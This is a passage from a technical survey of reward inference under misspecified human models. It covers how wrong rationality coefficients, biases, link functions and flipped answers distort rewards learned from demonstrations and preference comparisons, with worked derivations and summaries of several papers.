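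The printed proof assumes log-concavity of both the person's policy and the model, and it drops a term that is not a true KL divergence and could be negative. With unlimited data there is a shorter argument that avoids the problem. Let L(θ) be the model's average loss, −log P(a | s; θ), on the person's choices. The inferred θ minimises L, so by log-concavity

```
L(θ_true) − L(θ_inferred)  ≥  (c/2) ‖θ_inferred − θ_true‖²
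```

Each loss equals a constant plus the divergence between the person's actual choices and the model's predictions at that θ. Divergences are never negative, so the left side is at most the divergence at θ_true, and the bound follows. This version requires only the assumed model to be log-concave, which is useful because the learner can examine its own model but not the person's.

Log-concavity can fail in simple environments. Hong and colleagues give a three-by-three grid in which moving up from the centre is the best move if θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. Someone who moves up could therefore have a low θ or a high one, so the likelihood has two peaks. A slight change in behaviour could move the learner's estimate from one peak to the other.

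For maximum causal entropy demonstrators, there is more reassurance than the paper offers, because the average log-likelihood is concave in θ if the reward is linear in θ, the learner has the right transitions, and it weights each step by its discount factor. In the sum of log-probabilities along a demonstration, the soft values of the intermediate states cancel on average, which leaves the person's average return minus the soft value of the starting state. The return is linear in θ and the soft value is convex, so the difference is concave. How sharply it curves still depends on the environment and on how predictable the person is. In a single choice between two actions whose features differ by one unit, the curvature is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the preferred action. The factor 2/c is then 22 at p = 0.9 and 202 at p = 0.99.

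Two corollaries bound the divergence for particular mistakes, with soft values throughout. If the person believes in slightly wrong transitions, the divergence is at most

```
2 |A| R_max Δ / (1 − γ)²
```

where |A| is the number of actions, R_max the largest reward and Δ the largest total error in the person's next-state probabilities. If the person discounts by γ* and the learner assumes γ, it is at most

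```
2 |A| R_max |γ − γ*| / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ*))
```

Both bounds shrink to zero with the mistake, but they are very loose. In the room with the rug, a person with γ* = 0.89 and a learner with γ = 0.9 give a bound of about 55. The actual divergence on the first move, for Boltzmann choice with β = 1, is about 0.0009. The bounds also limit the squared error, so a guarantee ten times as tight requires a mistake a hundred times as small. (For unrestricted rewards, Skalse and Abate prove that no guarantee of this kind exists for a wrong discount factor or wrong transitions.)

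### Gridworlds, a moon lander and ten people

Hong and colleagues tested whether natural biases lead to small errors in the inferred reward, as in the theorem, or large ones, as with the spike. Their first environments were three grids of eight by four squares, with walls, lava, a goal worth 3 and a waypoint worth 1. An agent that entered the waypoint or the lava was stuck there, and 30 per cent of moves went in an unintended direction. The learner was given everything except the value of the goal, which it chose from 64 values between 1 and 4.

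Some simulated demonstrators underestimated how often moves go wrong. They headed for the distant goal when a cautious person would have settled for the waypoint, and a learner can mistake this for valuing the goal more. Others discounted future rewards too steeply and settled for the waypoint too readily. In all three grids, the reward error grew less than proportionally with the divergence, and small divergences came with small errors. The divergence predicted the reward error better than the size of the bias did. The same mistake about failed moves caused the largest reward error in the grid where it changed behaviour the most.

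The second environment was Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. The unknown parameter was the pad's horizontal position. The simulated demonstrators either misjudged how strongly the engines accelerate the craft or had not finished learning the game. The learner received 10,000 observations at a time, and the pattern was the same as in the grids.

Finally, ten people played a version with discrete controls. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways, especially when the pad was off-centre. The experimenters trained a policy to imitate all ten and treated it as the true human. They then gave the learner a series of human models that mixed this policy with a near-optimal one. The error in the inferred position shrank as the imitation policy's share of the mixture grew.

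These results are encouraging about ordinary biases, but the tests were easy. Each learner had to infer only one number, from a range in which every value made sense. In the grids, the goal was never worth less than the waypoint under any allowed reward, so the learner couldn't have ranked the two the wrong way round. Mixing in the true policy also guarantees that the divergence falls at every step, whereas a modeller who adds one realistic bias and leaves out another may not reduce it.

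### Opposite rewards, nearly the same behaviour

Skalse and Abate measure the reward error by STARC distance, which is 1 between rewards that rank policies in opposite orders. They call a person a δ-perturbation of the model if, for every reward, the person's policy is within δ of the policy the model predicts. They consider only perturbations whose policies the model would predict for some reward. They prove (Theorem 2) that the reward error is at most ε under all such perturbations exactly when the model always predicts policies more than δ apart for rewards more than ε apart.

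To see why the "only if" holds, suppose the model predicts policies within δ of each other for two distant rewards. A person could behave under the first reward as the model predicts for the second, and vice versa. Their behavior would stay within δ of the model's predictions, but the learner would infer the wrong reward in both cases.

Theorem 3 then shows that no continuous model passes, for any ε below 1 and any δ above 0. This rules out Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy models, which are both continuous. The rewards 0.001R and −0.001R are again an example, where R is any reward that makes some policies better than others. A Boltzmann demonstrator acts almost at random under either reward, so the two policies are nearly the same even though the rewards are opposites.

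Skalse and Abate concede that this example isn't worrying by itself, since few people care so little about everything. But they show that considering only rewards of some fixed length doesn't solve the problem. One can bring both rewards up to that length by adding the same large shaping term, which doesn't change behaviour or the ordering of policies.

A different restriction does work, although neither paper mentions it. Define a reward's effective length as its length after removing shaping and S'-redistribution, as STARC distance does. If the true reward and every reward the learner considers have effective lengths between two positive bounds, then for every ε there is some δ that makes the Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy models robust. This works because both models are continuous and give different policies to rewards that differ in more than shaping and S'-redistribution. On a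 closed and bounded set, this prevents distant rewards from producing arbitrarily similar policies. The lower bound excludes people who are almost indifferent, and the upper bound excludes people so consistent that their behaviour reveals little beyond which actions are best. The argument gives no value for δ, which may be tiny.

### How far the two papers really disagree

Skalse and Abate make three criticisms of the earlier paper by Hong and colleagues. It measures reward error by parameter distance, which is a poor guide to how a reward orders policies. Its theorems assume that a single reward fits the data best, which is false in most real cases. It also relies on strong log-concavity, an opaque condition that it leaves mostly unexamined. All three criticisms are fair, and Hong and colleagues list the same points among their limitations. They also warn that someone who relies on Theorem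 3 when its assumption fails could get a catastrophically bad reward without knowing it.

However, each complaint has a reply. Hong and colleagues chose parameter distance because nobody knows in advance where the reward will be used, and some environment will always amplify a small disagreement. A learner with a few fixed features can often identify a single best fit. The maximum causal entropy likelihood is concave, which answers part of the third complaint.

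Skalse and Abate's own Proposition 3 also gives a more exact answer to the first complaint. If the inferred reward differs from the true one by at most about ε times the true reward's effective length, the STARC distance is at most ε. So for a reward that is linear in fixed features, a bound on the error in the parameters gives a bound on STARC distance, after multiplying by a constant that depends on the features and dividing by the effective length. For the pair 0.001R and −0.001R, the effective length is so small that dividing by it makes the bound too large to be useful. The pessimistic theorem therefore shows that the optimistic theorem's guarantee, which covers people with definite preferences, can't extend to people who have almost none.

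The remaining disagreement is about worst and typical cases. A single bad pair of rewards is enough for a model to fail the definition of robustness. Skalse and Abate suggest a looser reading, in which one chooses a set that contains the true reward with high probability, such as all simple rewards, and makes the learner prefer rewards from that set. If the model is robust on the set, the error is small with high probability. Nobody has shown that such a set exists for real human rewards, so when a guarantee is needed, those who expect small errors to be harmless still have to prove it. The experiments are better evidence than the worst case for deciding whether to spend another year improving a human model.

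*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites both groups for the claim that reward inference can be highly brittle, although Hong and colleagues drew a more hopeful conclusion from their own results. To avoid assuming a human model, it proposes recording people on tasks with known rewards and training a network to map their behaviour directly to rewards. This approach instead assumes that people behave on the new task much as they did on the recorded ones.

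### Confident answers about the wrong thing

All of this literature concerns demonstrations. The results for comparisons in the rest of this part are derivations that use the same methods.

The negative result also holds here, and it is more deceptive. Let R be the usual reward in the room, and let S be a pure shaping reward, with Φ equal to 3 on the two squares next to the goal (the rug and the top right corner) and 0 elsewhere. One person judges clips by S + 0.001R and another by S − 0.001R. As before, the two people rank all policies in opposite orders. The first wants the robot to take the detour, and the second wants it to step on and off the rug forever.

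With β = 1 and γ = 0.9, the two give almost identical answers when they compare one-step clips. Each prefers a step from the start onto the rug over a step up with probability 0.937, because the rug is next to the goal. Their probabilities differ by at most 0.007 for any pair of single steps. A Bradley-Terry learner whose model of people is wrong by that much could infer either reward. The same swap as before shows that no continuous model of comparisons is robust to small perturbations.

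A researcher can easily see when a nearly indifferent demonstrator is behaving almost at random. These two people give firm answers, and a researcher who saw 94 per cent agreement would probably think the data were good. But the agreement is about which squares are promising and contains almost no information about which policy is better. Comparisons of whole episodes reveal the problem, because the shaping terms cancel. The first person prefers the detour to the quick route with probability 0.5006 and the second with probability 0.4994. A researcher would need about six million answers to reliably distinguish either person's choices from coin flips.

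### A bound for comparisons

The positive result is simpler than for demonstrations. Let the reward be linear in features, so that the return of a clip is θ · φ, where φ adds up the clip's (discounted) features. For a pair of clips, let x be the difference between their feature totals. With β = 1, the model predicts a preference of σ(θ · x), where σ is the logistic function. With unlimited data, the gradient of the learner's loss at the true θ is

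```
average over pairs of  (predicted probability − actual probability) × x
```

If the model is right, this is zero and the true θ is the minimum. If the model is wrong, the gradient is no longer than e × D, where e is the average absolute error in the predicted probabilities and D is the length of the largest feature difference. The inferred θ is the point where the gradient reaches zero. If the loss has a curvature of at least κ in every direction between the two points, the learner can't have to go far:

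```
‖θ_inferred − θ_true‖  ≤  e × D / κ
```

The parameter error is therefore proportional to the average error in the probabilities, whatever form that error takes. With comparisons, the learner's loss is always convex, so nothing like the two-peaked likelihood can arise. The bound also doesn't involve a planner. The same argument works for demonstrations if the loss is convex, but x becomes the change in log-probability per unit of θ, which depends on Q-values and therefore on everything that might happen later. This can make D much larger, but it also tends to raise the curvature, so comparing the bounds doesn't settle which source is better.

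The bound assumes that the feature totals are correct. If the learner can't see the full state and has to estimate it, the totals are wrong. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) finds that errors in the estimated states enter through the feature totals and accumulate along the trajectory. These errors should therefore be smaller for short clips.

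The effect of a small model error on the inferred reward then depends on κ. One reason κ can be small is that the pairs hardly vary some feature, such as the number of steps when every route shown reaches the goal in four. Pukdee and colleagues call this quantity connectivity, and for linear rewards it is the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix of the features. Their bound on the error from limited data is also inversely proportional to connectivity. In their simulations, accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but high connectivity didn't guarantee good accuracy.

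The other reason is that people may be too sure of their answers. The curvature that one pair contributes is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5, 0.0099 at p = 0.99 and 0.001 at p = 0.999. Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999 differ by less than one percentage point but correspond to return gaps of 4.6 and 6.9. The table shows what happens if people choose the better clip one percentage point less often than the model predicts for their true reward.

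| Predicted preference | True gap in return | Inferred gap | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 20% |
| 0.82 | 1.52 | 1.45 | 4% |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 3.89 | 15% |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 4.50 | 35% |

At 0.99, an error of one point in the other direction would make the gap infinite. Relative errors matter more than absolute ones, because doubling the whole reward is harmless but doubling only the rug penalty isn't. The relative error is smallest for comparisons that people get right a little over 80 per cent of the time. Demonstrations are also safest when they come from people in the middle, between those who barely care and those who never waver.

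Pukdee and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they multiplied a simulated reward by different factors. Larger factors made pairs easier to order but lowered the connectivity. Choosing the losing answers to raise connectivity improved accuracy when the factor was large, but when it was small, the differences in reward between answers were too small for any choice of pairs to help.

### Extreme preferences and unseen pairs

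A learned reward also has to predict preferences between options that nobody compared, and extreme probabilities do the most harm there. Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, study three options where people compare A with C and C with B, and the model works out A against B. Their Theorem 1 covers every smooth, symmetric and strictly increasing link function. For any factor M, there are preferences so strong that a small change in the observed probability produces a change more than M times as large in the unseen one. Under Bradley-Terry, the factor is

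```
q (1 − q) / (p + q − 2pq − 1)²
```

where p is the probability of preferring A to C and q that of preferring C to B.

In the paper's example, the probability p that A beats C is 0.99 and the probability q that C beats B is 0.02, so both A and B beat C nearly every time. A small error in p changes the predicted preference for A over B by about 22 times as much. If training leaves p at 0.9801, the model predicts a preference for A over B of 0.50. If p ends up at 0.9999, the formula gives 0.995 (the paper prints 0.96). Both values of p are within one per cent of the data. The prediction varies this much because comparisons with C reveal little about how A compares with B, just as seeing two strong chess players each beat the same beginner reveals little about which of them is better.

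How common such cases are depends on the data. If p and q were equally likely to take any values, the factor would exceed 2 in about 7 per cent of cases and 10 in about 0.3 per cent. Datasets built from obviously good and obviously bad answers will have far more such cases. According to Xu and Kankanhalli, a developer can model strong preferences faithfully and accept the fragility, or model them as weaker than they are and lose some information. They think the first option may suit a model that only has to suppress unsafe behaviour in a narrow domain. They also suggest asking for rankings of three or more options, and prove that the probability of a whole ranking is less often this sensitive. Part of the reason is that any one ranking of many options has a low probability, so the proof doesn't establish that the underlying scores are more accurate.

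To see whether trained systems behave this way, they fine-tuned the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct on invented preferences among dogs, cats and birds, using direct preference optimisation, which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model. In each dataset, the first animal was preferred to the second 99 per cent of the time, and the second was preferred to the third at a rate that they varied from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of five points. No example compared the first with the third. As the rate changed, the trained model's preferences jumped from near 0 to near 1 over a comparatively small range. Some of the jumps fell outside the region where the formula predicts high sensitivity, which they attribute to the model's existing biases and to optimisation difficulties. The experiment therefore confirms that small changes in data can have large effects, but it is weaker support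 for the formula.

Removing a few comparisons can also reverse a near-tie. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, studied Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models with a Bradley-Terry model fitted to users' votes. They searched for the votes whose removal would change the ranking most, then refitted the scores without them. Removing just two votes, 0.003 per cent of the total, changed which model ranked first. The rankings from MT-bench, which uses expert judges and carefully written prompts, were much more robust.

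Pukdee and colleagues point out that the inferred gap between two scores keeps the right sign as long as its error is smaller than the true gap, so a small error can cause such a reversal only when the true scores are close. A leaderboard's users may care a great deal about who comes first, but a robot that optimises the inferred reward loses little by choosing the slightly worse of two nearly equal routes, provided that the scores of all the other routes are about right.

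## A wrong temperature or a wrong shape of noise

Learners usually guess the rationality coefficient β. According to Ghosal and colleagues, earlier work often left it out, which amounts to setting it to 1, or used one fixed value for every kind of feedback. A single wrong value often does no harm if the learner can choose the scale of the reward. Problems arise when the scale is constrained or when the amount of noise changes from one question to the next.

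### One wrong β only changes the scale

In the Bradley-Terry model and in both noisy models of a demonstrator, β and the reward affect the predictions only through their product, so doubling every reward and halving β changes nothing. This is plain from the Bradley-Terry and Boltzmann formulas, which *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) uses together to learn from both kinds of data. For a maximum causal entropy demonstrator, multiplying the equations for the soft values by β gives

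```
β V_soft(s)    = log Σ_a exp(β Q_soft(s, a))
β Q_soft(s, a) = expected value of β R(s, a, s') + γ β V_soft(s')
```

The reward appears here only as βR, so a learner that assumes β when the true coefficient is β* infers the true reward multiplied by β*/β. If the owner of the room with the rug has β* = 0.5 and the learner assumes 1, it infers −2 for the rug and 5 for the goal. The detour is then worth 3.65 and the quick route 2.5, so the robot correctly takes the detour.

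Even if the person doesn't follow the model, two learners that assume different values of β infer rewards that differ only in scale. Both learners can make exactly the same set of predictions, so they settle on the same ones for any dataset.

For maximum causal entropy, rescaling the reward cancels a wrong β exactly only if the bonus for unpredictability has a weight of 1/β. In the formula that Ghosal and colleagues print, the weight is always 1, so a wrong β also changes how much the demonstrator is assumed to value having several good options. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) uses the right weight and states the rescaling result for demonstrations.

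Scale does matter if the robot doesn't simply maximise the inferred reward. Language-model developers usually maximise reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model, and doubling the reward halves the effect of that penalty. Kallus (2025) points out in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* that the scale stops mattering if the developer fixes how far the model may move instead of the weight of the penalty. Villin and colleagues consider a robot that also gets a bonus for acting unpredictably. For small mismatches, they bound the extra loss by a constant times (β*/β − 1)². An error of 10 per cent in β therefore adds a loss of at most 1 per cent of that constant, but more demonstrations don't reduce this loss.

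### When the learner can't rescale

Suppose the learner only considers rewards between −10 and 10. The owner compares single steps with a neutral step, with β* = 0.3, and the learner assumes β = 0.1. The best fit would be 30 for the goal and −12 for the rug, but the bounds limit these to 10 and −10. If something then blocks the top row, the inferred return of crossing the rug is −10 + 0.9 × 10 = −1, so the robot stays where it is, although crossing has a true return of 5. Only an underestimate of β causes this problem, because an overestimate makes the best-fitting rewards smaller. Villin and colleagues' result accordingly requires the rescaled reward to lie within the learner's bound.

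Ghosal and colleagues fix the scale of the reward in their experiments. Each reward is a list of four numbers whose squares add up to 1, so the learner can only choose their proportions. A wrong β can then distort the reward even with unlimited data. As an example that isn't from their paper, suppose the true weights on two features are 0.8 and 0.6, a ratio of 1.33. Each comparison shows two clips that differ by one unit of a single feature, and people answer with β* = 1.

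| Assumed β | Inferred ratio if people compare both features equally often | Inferred ratio if people compare the first feature four times as often |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.30 | 4.2 |
| 1 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 5 | 5.9 | 0.18 |

With balanced questions, assuming a β five times too low has little effect, while assuming one five times too high gives the second feature almost no weight. A learner that assumes β = 5 predicts almost unanimous answers about any feature with a large weight. People disagree about both features, so the learner fits their answers better by giving one of them a weight near zero. With unbalanced questions, both errors are serious. Too low a β exaggerates the weight of the feature people compare most often, and too high a β understates it, because most of the unexpected answers are about that feature.

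A prior, the learner's belief about the reward before it sees any data, is a softer version of the same restriction. Overestimating β by a factor of three has the same effect on the proportions of the inferred reward as using the right β with a prior that expects rewards three times as large. Thousands of answers will outweigh a prior that allows every scale, but five may not.

### Three propositions about overestimating β

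Ghosal and colleagues conclude that when nobody can estimate β well, it is better to guess too low than too high. They support this with three propositions, two of which need correcting.

According to Proposition 1, if the person is optimal, the true reward is a maximum-likelihood estimate for any assumed β. The proof maximises only the numerator of the choice formula, exp(β r(c)), and drops the sum in the denominator, and the claim can be false for finite β. In the example with two features, an optimal person always prefers more of each, but a learner with β = 1 assigns a higher likelihood to equal weights of 0.71 than to the true weights of 0.8 and 0.6. But as β grows, the likelihood of every reward under which the person's choices are uniquely best approaches the same maximum.

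Proposition 2 states that the learner becomes more confident as the assumed β rises, but its proof compares only the two extremes. At β = 0 the learner learns nothing, and at infinite β it rules out every reward under which the person's choice was not the best one. Between these extremes, confidence can fall as β rises. Suppose the chosen option beats the alternative by 1 under one candidate reward and by 2 under another. The two candidates are equally likely at β = 0, the second is more likely at β = 1, and they are nearly equally likely again at β = 100. Confidence still rises overall when the person's choice is not the best option under some of the candidates.

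Proposition 3 is the most useful, and its proof is sound. If the person makes a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of the true reward is at most

```
exp(−β × (return of the best option − return of the chosen option))
```

In the room, stepping onto the rug costs 2.29. The true reward therefore gives that step a likelihood of at most 0.10 if the learner assumes β = 1, and of about 1 in 94,000 if it assumes β = 5. Compare this with a reward under which both moves are equally good, so that each has a likelihood of one half. At β = 1, three correct moves are enough to outweigh one slip and make the true reward more likely again. At β = 5, it takes sixteen. An owner with β* = 1 slips about once in eleven moves, so a learner that assumes 5 and can't rescale will keep preferring the indifferent reward however long it watches. (A learner that could rescale would divide the true reward by five and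 have no problem.)

### Fitting β in simulation

Ghosal and colleagues ran their experiments in a ten-by-ten grid of squares in four colours, with a goal in one corner and a 10 per cent chance that a move went wrong. The reward depended on the colours. Simulated people gave demonstrations, comparisons or "e-stops", which mark the point at which the person would have stopped the robot. The learner received five pieces of feedback and optimised the average of the rewards it still considered possible. The performance loss was 0 if the learner did as well as it would have by optimising the true reward, and 1 if it did as badly as acting at random.

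The experimenters compared a learner using the default β = 1 with one given the true β and one using a β fitted beforehand. To fit β, they gave the simulated person four known rewards and collected five pieces of feedback on each. The average error in the fitted β was 0.054 for demonstrations, 0.060 for comparisons and 0.048 for e-stops. For all three kinds of feedback, the fitted β worked about as well as the true one. The default did much worse when the simulated person was noisier than β = 1 implies, but hardly any worse when the person was more reliable. The inferred rewards were also less accurate in the more reliable case, but this made little difference to behaviour.

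*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found the same asymmetry for demonstrations with a different algorithm. Slightly underestimating β appeared to be better than overestimating it. The experiment tested every pairing of true and assumed β across four levels, from random to optimal behaviour, with 30 random seeds. The choice of assumed β explained more of the variation in results with 15 demonstrations than with one, so it still matters after collecting a few more demonstrations.

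Ghosal and colleagues then simulated people who were biased as well as noisy. Myopic people discounted the future too steeply. People with an "extremal" bias attended to the most intense moment of a path and neglected the rest. Optimists and pessimists overestimated the chance of good and bad outcomes, respectively. All of them chose noisily with β = 1 according to their distorted values, so the default learner's β was correct and its only error was ignoring the bias. Even so, fitting β reduced the performance loss when learning from myopic and extremal demonstrators. For people with both biases, the loss was 0.37 with the default, 0.11 with a fitted β and 0.05 with a perfect model of the bias, with standard errors of about 0.1.

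Fitting β makes the learner give the data less weight but can't correct a bias. This helps if the bias leads to behaviour that is unlikely under the assumed model. For myopic demonstrators, lowering the default β to 0.5 removed most of the advantage of fitting, and raising it to 5 made the default do even worse. Fitting made no difference for optimists and pessimists. Their best-fitting β varied a lot from one reward to another, so a value fitted on known rewards worked badly for a new one. With the most extreme biases, every candidate reward explained the behaviour about equally well, so the true reward couldn't be identified with any value of β.

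Fitting also helped when myopic people made comparisons. However, even the learner with a perfect model of the bias recovered the reward over a narrower range of discount factors from comparisons than from demonstrations. For e-stops, fitting improved the results slightly, but not significantly.

### Which kind of feedback tells the learner more

β also affects how much the learner can expect to find out from each kind of feedback. A demonstration is a choice among all the paths the person could take, so one might expect it always to be more informative than a choice between two. Ghosal and colleagues found that this holds only for fairly reliable people. When they gave simulated people the same β for both tasks, comparisons told the learner more at low β and demonstrations told it more at high β.

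They explain the result with a toy problem in which most options reveal little about the reward. A noisy demonstrator usually picks one of these, while a learner that asks for a comparison can offer two options that do reveal something. In their example, the switch came at about β = 1. The approximate formulas for a single choice at low β (again a derivation, not part of the paper) make the reason clearer:

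```
information from a free choice among all options  ≈  (β²/2) × V
information from comparing A with B               ≈  (β²/8) × variance of (r(A) − r(B))
```

Both variances are over the rewards that the learner still considers possible. V is the variance of the difference between an option's reward and the mean reward of all the options, averaged over the options. The learner can't choose which option a demonstrator takes, but it can choose A and B to make their variance as large as possible. If it picks the pair at random, a comparison is only about half as informative as a free choice, so the advantage of comparisons with noisy people depends on choosing the pair well. At high β, a comparison can still provide at most one bit because it has two possible answers, whereas a choice among a thousand paths can provide almost ten.

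A learner that picks its own questions uses β both to decide what to ask and to interpret the answer. In one simulation, the true β was 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for e-stops, while the default learner assumed 1 for all three. Knowing the true values mattered most for deciding what to ask, because the default learner underrated comparisons. In another simulation, the true β was 1 for demonstrations, 0.5 for comparisons and 0.1 for e-stops, while the default learner assumed 10 for all three. It still mostly asked for demonstrations, which was right, but gave them far too much weight, so knowing the true values mattered more for interpreting the answers.

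Finally, seven people aged 21 to 58 gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards that the experimenters had shown them. Demonstrating was deliberately hard, because the grid moved at six steps per second and the agent kept sliding in its last direction if the person pressed nothing. Comparing was easy, because people had no time limit and saw how long each path spent on each colour. The learner fitted β on four of the rewards and was tested on the fifth, for a total of 35 trials. Fitting β improved on the default for demonstrations (p = 0.02) and for a learner that chose between the two kinds of feedback (p = 0.0001), but not significantly for comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly.

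The study confirms that β can differ widely between two tasks for the same person. But the 35 trials come from seven people, so the p-values probably overstate the evidence if the tests treated the trials as independent. The calibration also requires people to pursue a reward because they were told to, and Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that this may be difficult to arrange outside such games.

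### Noise that changes from question to question

Suppose a robot that tidies a room can leave a chair out of place, which lowers the owner's reward by 1, or leave a faint stain on the rug, which lowers it by 2. People who watch clips of the robot notice the chair at once but easily overlook the stain. When they compare a perfect clip with one that shows the misplaced chair, β is 3 and they prefer the perfect clip 95 per cent of the time. When the other clip shows the stain instead, β is 1 and they prefer the perfect clip 88 per cent of the time.

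A learner that assumes β = 1 throughout infers a cost of 3 for the chair and 2 for the stain. If the robot has time to fix only one, it straightens the chair when it should remove the stain. No other single β would help, because every value gives the same ratio between the two costs. The model fits the answers perfectly, and more answers to the same two questions would only increase the learner's confidence in the wrong ratio.

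Asking people to compare the chair with the stain directly helps. If they answer with β = 1, 73 per cent prefer the clip with the chair out of place. No reward fits all three results, and if people answer the three questions equally often, the closest fit has penalties of 2.1 for the chair and 2.8 for the stain. The ratio is still wrong, but the robot now makes the right choice.

This kind of error does less harm when the learner infers rewards from demonstrations. If β varies from state to state, a Boltzmann demonstrator still takes the best action most often in every state, so by Skalse and Abate's Theorem 3.1 the learner infers the right optimal policy for that environment. For example, when the owner has time to deal with only the chair or the stain, they choose the stain more often at any β above zero. Comparisons of fragments don't give the same guarantee, because the learner has to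 infer the trade-off between the chair and the stain from comparisons of other things.

But this protection requires a reward flexible enough to fit every state separately. Suppose the reward depends only on the numbers of misplaced chairs and stains, and the owner has only dealt with one problem at a time. The learner then infers 3 and 2 from demonstrations as well, and gets the trade-off wrong when both problems occur together.

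Comparisons are just as robust when β depends only on the prompt given to a language model. The same factor then multiplies the score of every answer to that prompt, so a sufficiently flexible reward model still ranks the answers to each prompt correctly.

Some recent methods let β vary. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) adjusts it for each comparison according to how well the answer probably reflects the true reward, so less reliable answers count for less. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) gives each feature of a demonstration its own β, on the grounds that people pay more attention to some features than to others. After the robot asks the person to attend to neglected features, it uses a separate set of β values for the new demonstrations.

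Both methods need information from outside the answers. An agreement rate of 95 per cent could mean a gap of 3 with β = 1 or a gap of 1 with β = 3, and the answers to that one question cannot distinguish the two. If the method wrongly treats people as unreliable about stains, it will distort the reward in a new way.

### The wrong link function

β can also be the same for every question while the shape of the curve is wrong. Suppose people prefer A to B with probability F(θ* · x), where x is the difference between the clips' feature totals, θ* holds the true weights and F is some increasing curve. The learner assumes that F is logistic. Ruud (1983), in econometrics, and Li and Duan (1989), in statistics, gave conditions under which the inferred weights still have the right proportions. The main condition is that among all pairs with the same true gap, the average of x is proportional to that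 gap.

This holds because the logistic loss is convex in the predicted gap. People answer all pairs that share a true gap with the same probabilities, so for any weights θ, replacing each predicted gap θ · x in such a group with the group's average never increases the loss. Under the condition, that average is the same multiple of the true gap in every group, which is what a multiple of θ* would predict. Some multiple of θ* therefore fits at least as well as any other weights.

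The condition holds if the feature differences follow a normal distribution, even if the features are correlated. Pairs of clips that differ in many features at once may come close to this distribution. Pairs that differ in only one feature don't, and pairs that an algorithm chose for being informative generally don't either. The result also applies only to linear rewards.

Suppose the condition doesn't hold and people press the wrong button 10 per cent of the time. If they prefer a clip with probability p, they choose it with probability 0.1 + 0.8p, which never exceeds 0.9 however bad the other clip is.

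| True harm | Observed preference for the harmless clip | Inferred harm (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 2.05 |
| 8 | 0.90 | 2.19 |

If the data consist only of such pairs, the inferred harms keep their ranking, but the large ones shrink the most. A robot choosing between one harm of 8 and three harms of 1 compares 2.19 with 3 × 0.78 = 2.34 and causes the harm of 8. A demonstrator who occasionally presses the wrong button distorts the inferred gaps in much the same way. But the best action usually remains the most common one in each state, so the optimal policy can still be recovered in the states the person demonstrated.

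Pooling people with different values of β has the same effect as a wrong link function. If half have β = 0.2 and half have β = 5, a learner that assumes β = 1 infers reward gaps of 1.2, 1.4 and 1.7 when the true gaps are 1, 2 and 4.

### Learning the link function from the data

Kallus avoids choosing a curve at all and lets the learner fit any increasing one along with the reward. This seems too permissive at first, since one could stretch all the gaps and bend the curve to compensate. What prevents this is that gaps add up. If A beats B by u and B beats C by v, then A beats C by u + v. A function m that stretches the gaps must keep this true, so

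```
m(u + v) = m(u) + m(v)
```

Among increasing functions, only a straight line through zero satisfies this. His Theorem 3 applies this argument to data, provided the process that produces the comparisons can pair any two of three answers to the same prompt, with gaps that cover the whole range. The rewards are then fixed up to one overall scale and a constant for each prompt, neither of which changes the best answer.

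He tested the idea on simulated preferences, varying the curve. At the far end of the range, the simulated people almost ignored small differences: they agreed 56 per cent of the time when the gap was 1 and 94 per cent when it was 2. He ran the experiment 1,000 times, with 1,000 comparisons in each run. All the methods did well when the true curve was logistic, but direct preference optimisation got steadily worse as the curve moved away from that shape. A method that estimates the curve by regression did best throughout. Another, which fits the best increasing curve for each candidate reward, was less accurate but hardly got worse.

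He also trained a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, on answers to 5,000 prompts, using another model's scores in place of human judgement. The pattern was similar, but he recommends reading the result qualitatively because he ran only four repetitions. The two methods that estimate the curve were also noisier than in the simulations. The most stable alternative to direct preference optimisation was the method that compares pairs with other pairs, but it still uses a logistic loss and had performed worse in the simulations when the curve was far from logistic.

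None of these methods solves the problem of the chair and the stain, because they all assume that one curve applies to every question. Kallus also considers curves that differ between questions, provided that people still choose the better option more than half the time. The learner can then rely only on which option the majority prefers. For linear rewards and sufficiently varied pairs, this is enough to recover the reward up to scale, but learning is slow. The error shrinks with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes eight times as much data, compared with four times at the usual square-root rate. For much more flexible rewards, such as those a neural network can represent, recovery up to scale is generally impossible, because very different rewards can imply the same majority choice on every question.

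### Wrong answers that depend on the question

A fixed rate of wrong answers is easy to correct if the learner knows the rate. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, argue that the rate in real data depends on the question, since annotators make more mistakes on long or confusing texts. They write the probability of the recorded answer as

```
(1 − ε) p + ε (1 − p)
```

where p is the probability under Bradley-Terry and ε is the chance that something flips this particular answer. An ε that varies between questions can do what a fixed rate below one half can't, which is to reverse the inferred order of two harms.

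Their method estimates ε from the length of the two texts, how predictable they are to the language model, and the current gap between the model's scores for them. It then trains the language model on the corrected probabilities. An answer with an estimated ε of 0.5 has no influence, and one with a higher estimate counts in favour of the text that was not chosen. The potential benefit is large. They cite Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), who found that a 10 per cent increase in flipped answers can lower a trained model's win rate by 30 per cent.

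However, the correction depends on an accurate estimate of ε. If 60 per cent of people choose A, the true preference could be 0.6 with no flips or 0.9 with a flip rate of 0.375. The learner can distinguish these cases only by assuming that ε follows a simple formula, which takes the model's current ratings of the texts as one of its inputs. A model that starts out wrong about some kind of question could therefore treat people's correct answers as mistakes.

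### People who disagree

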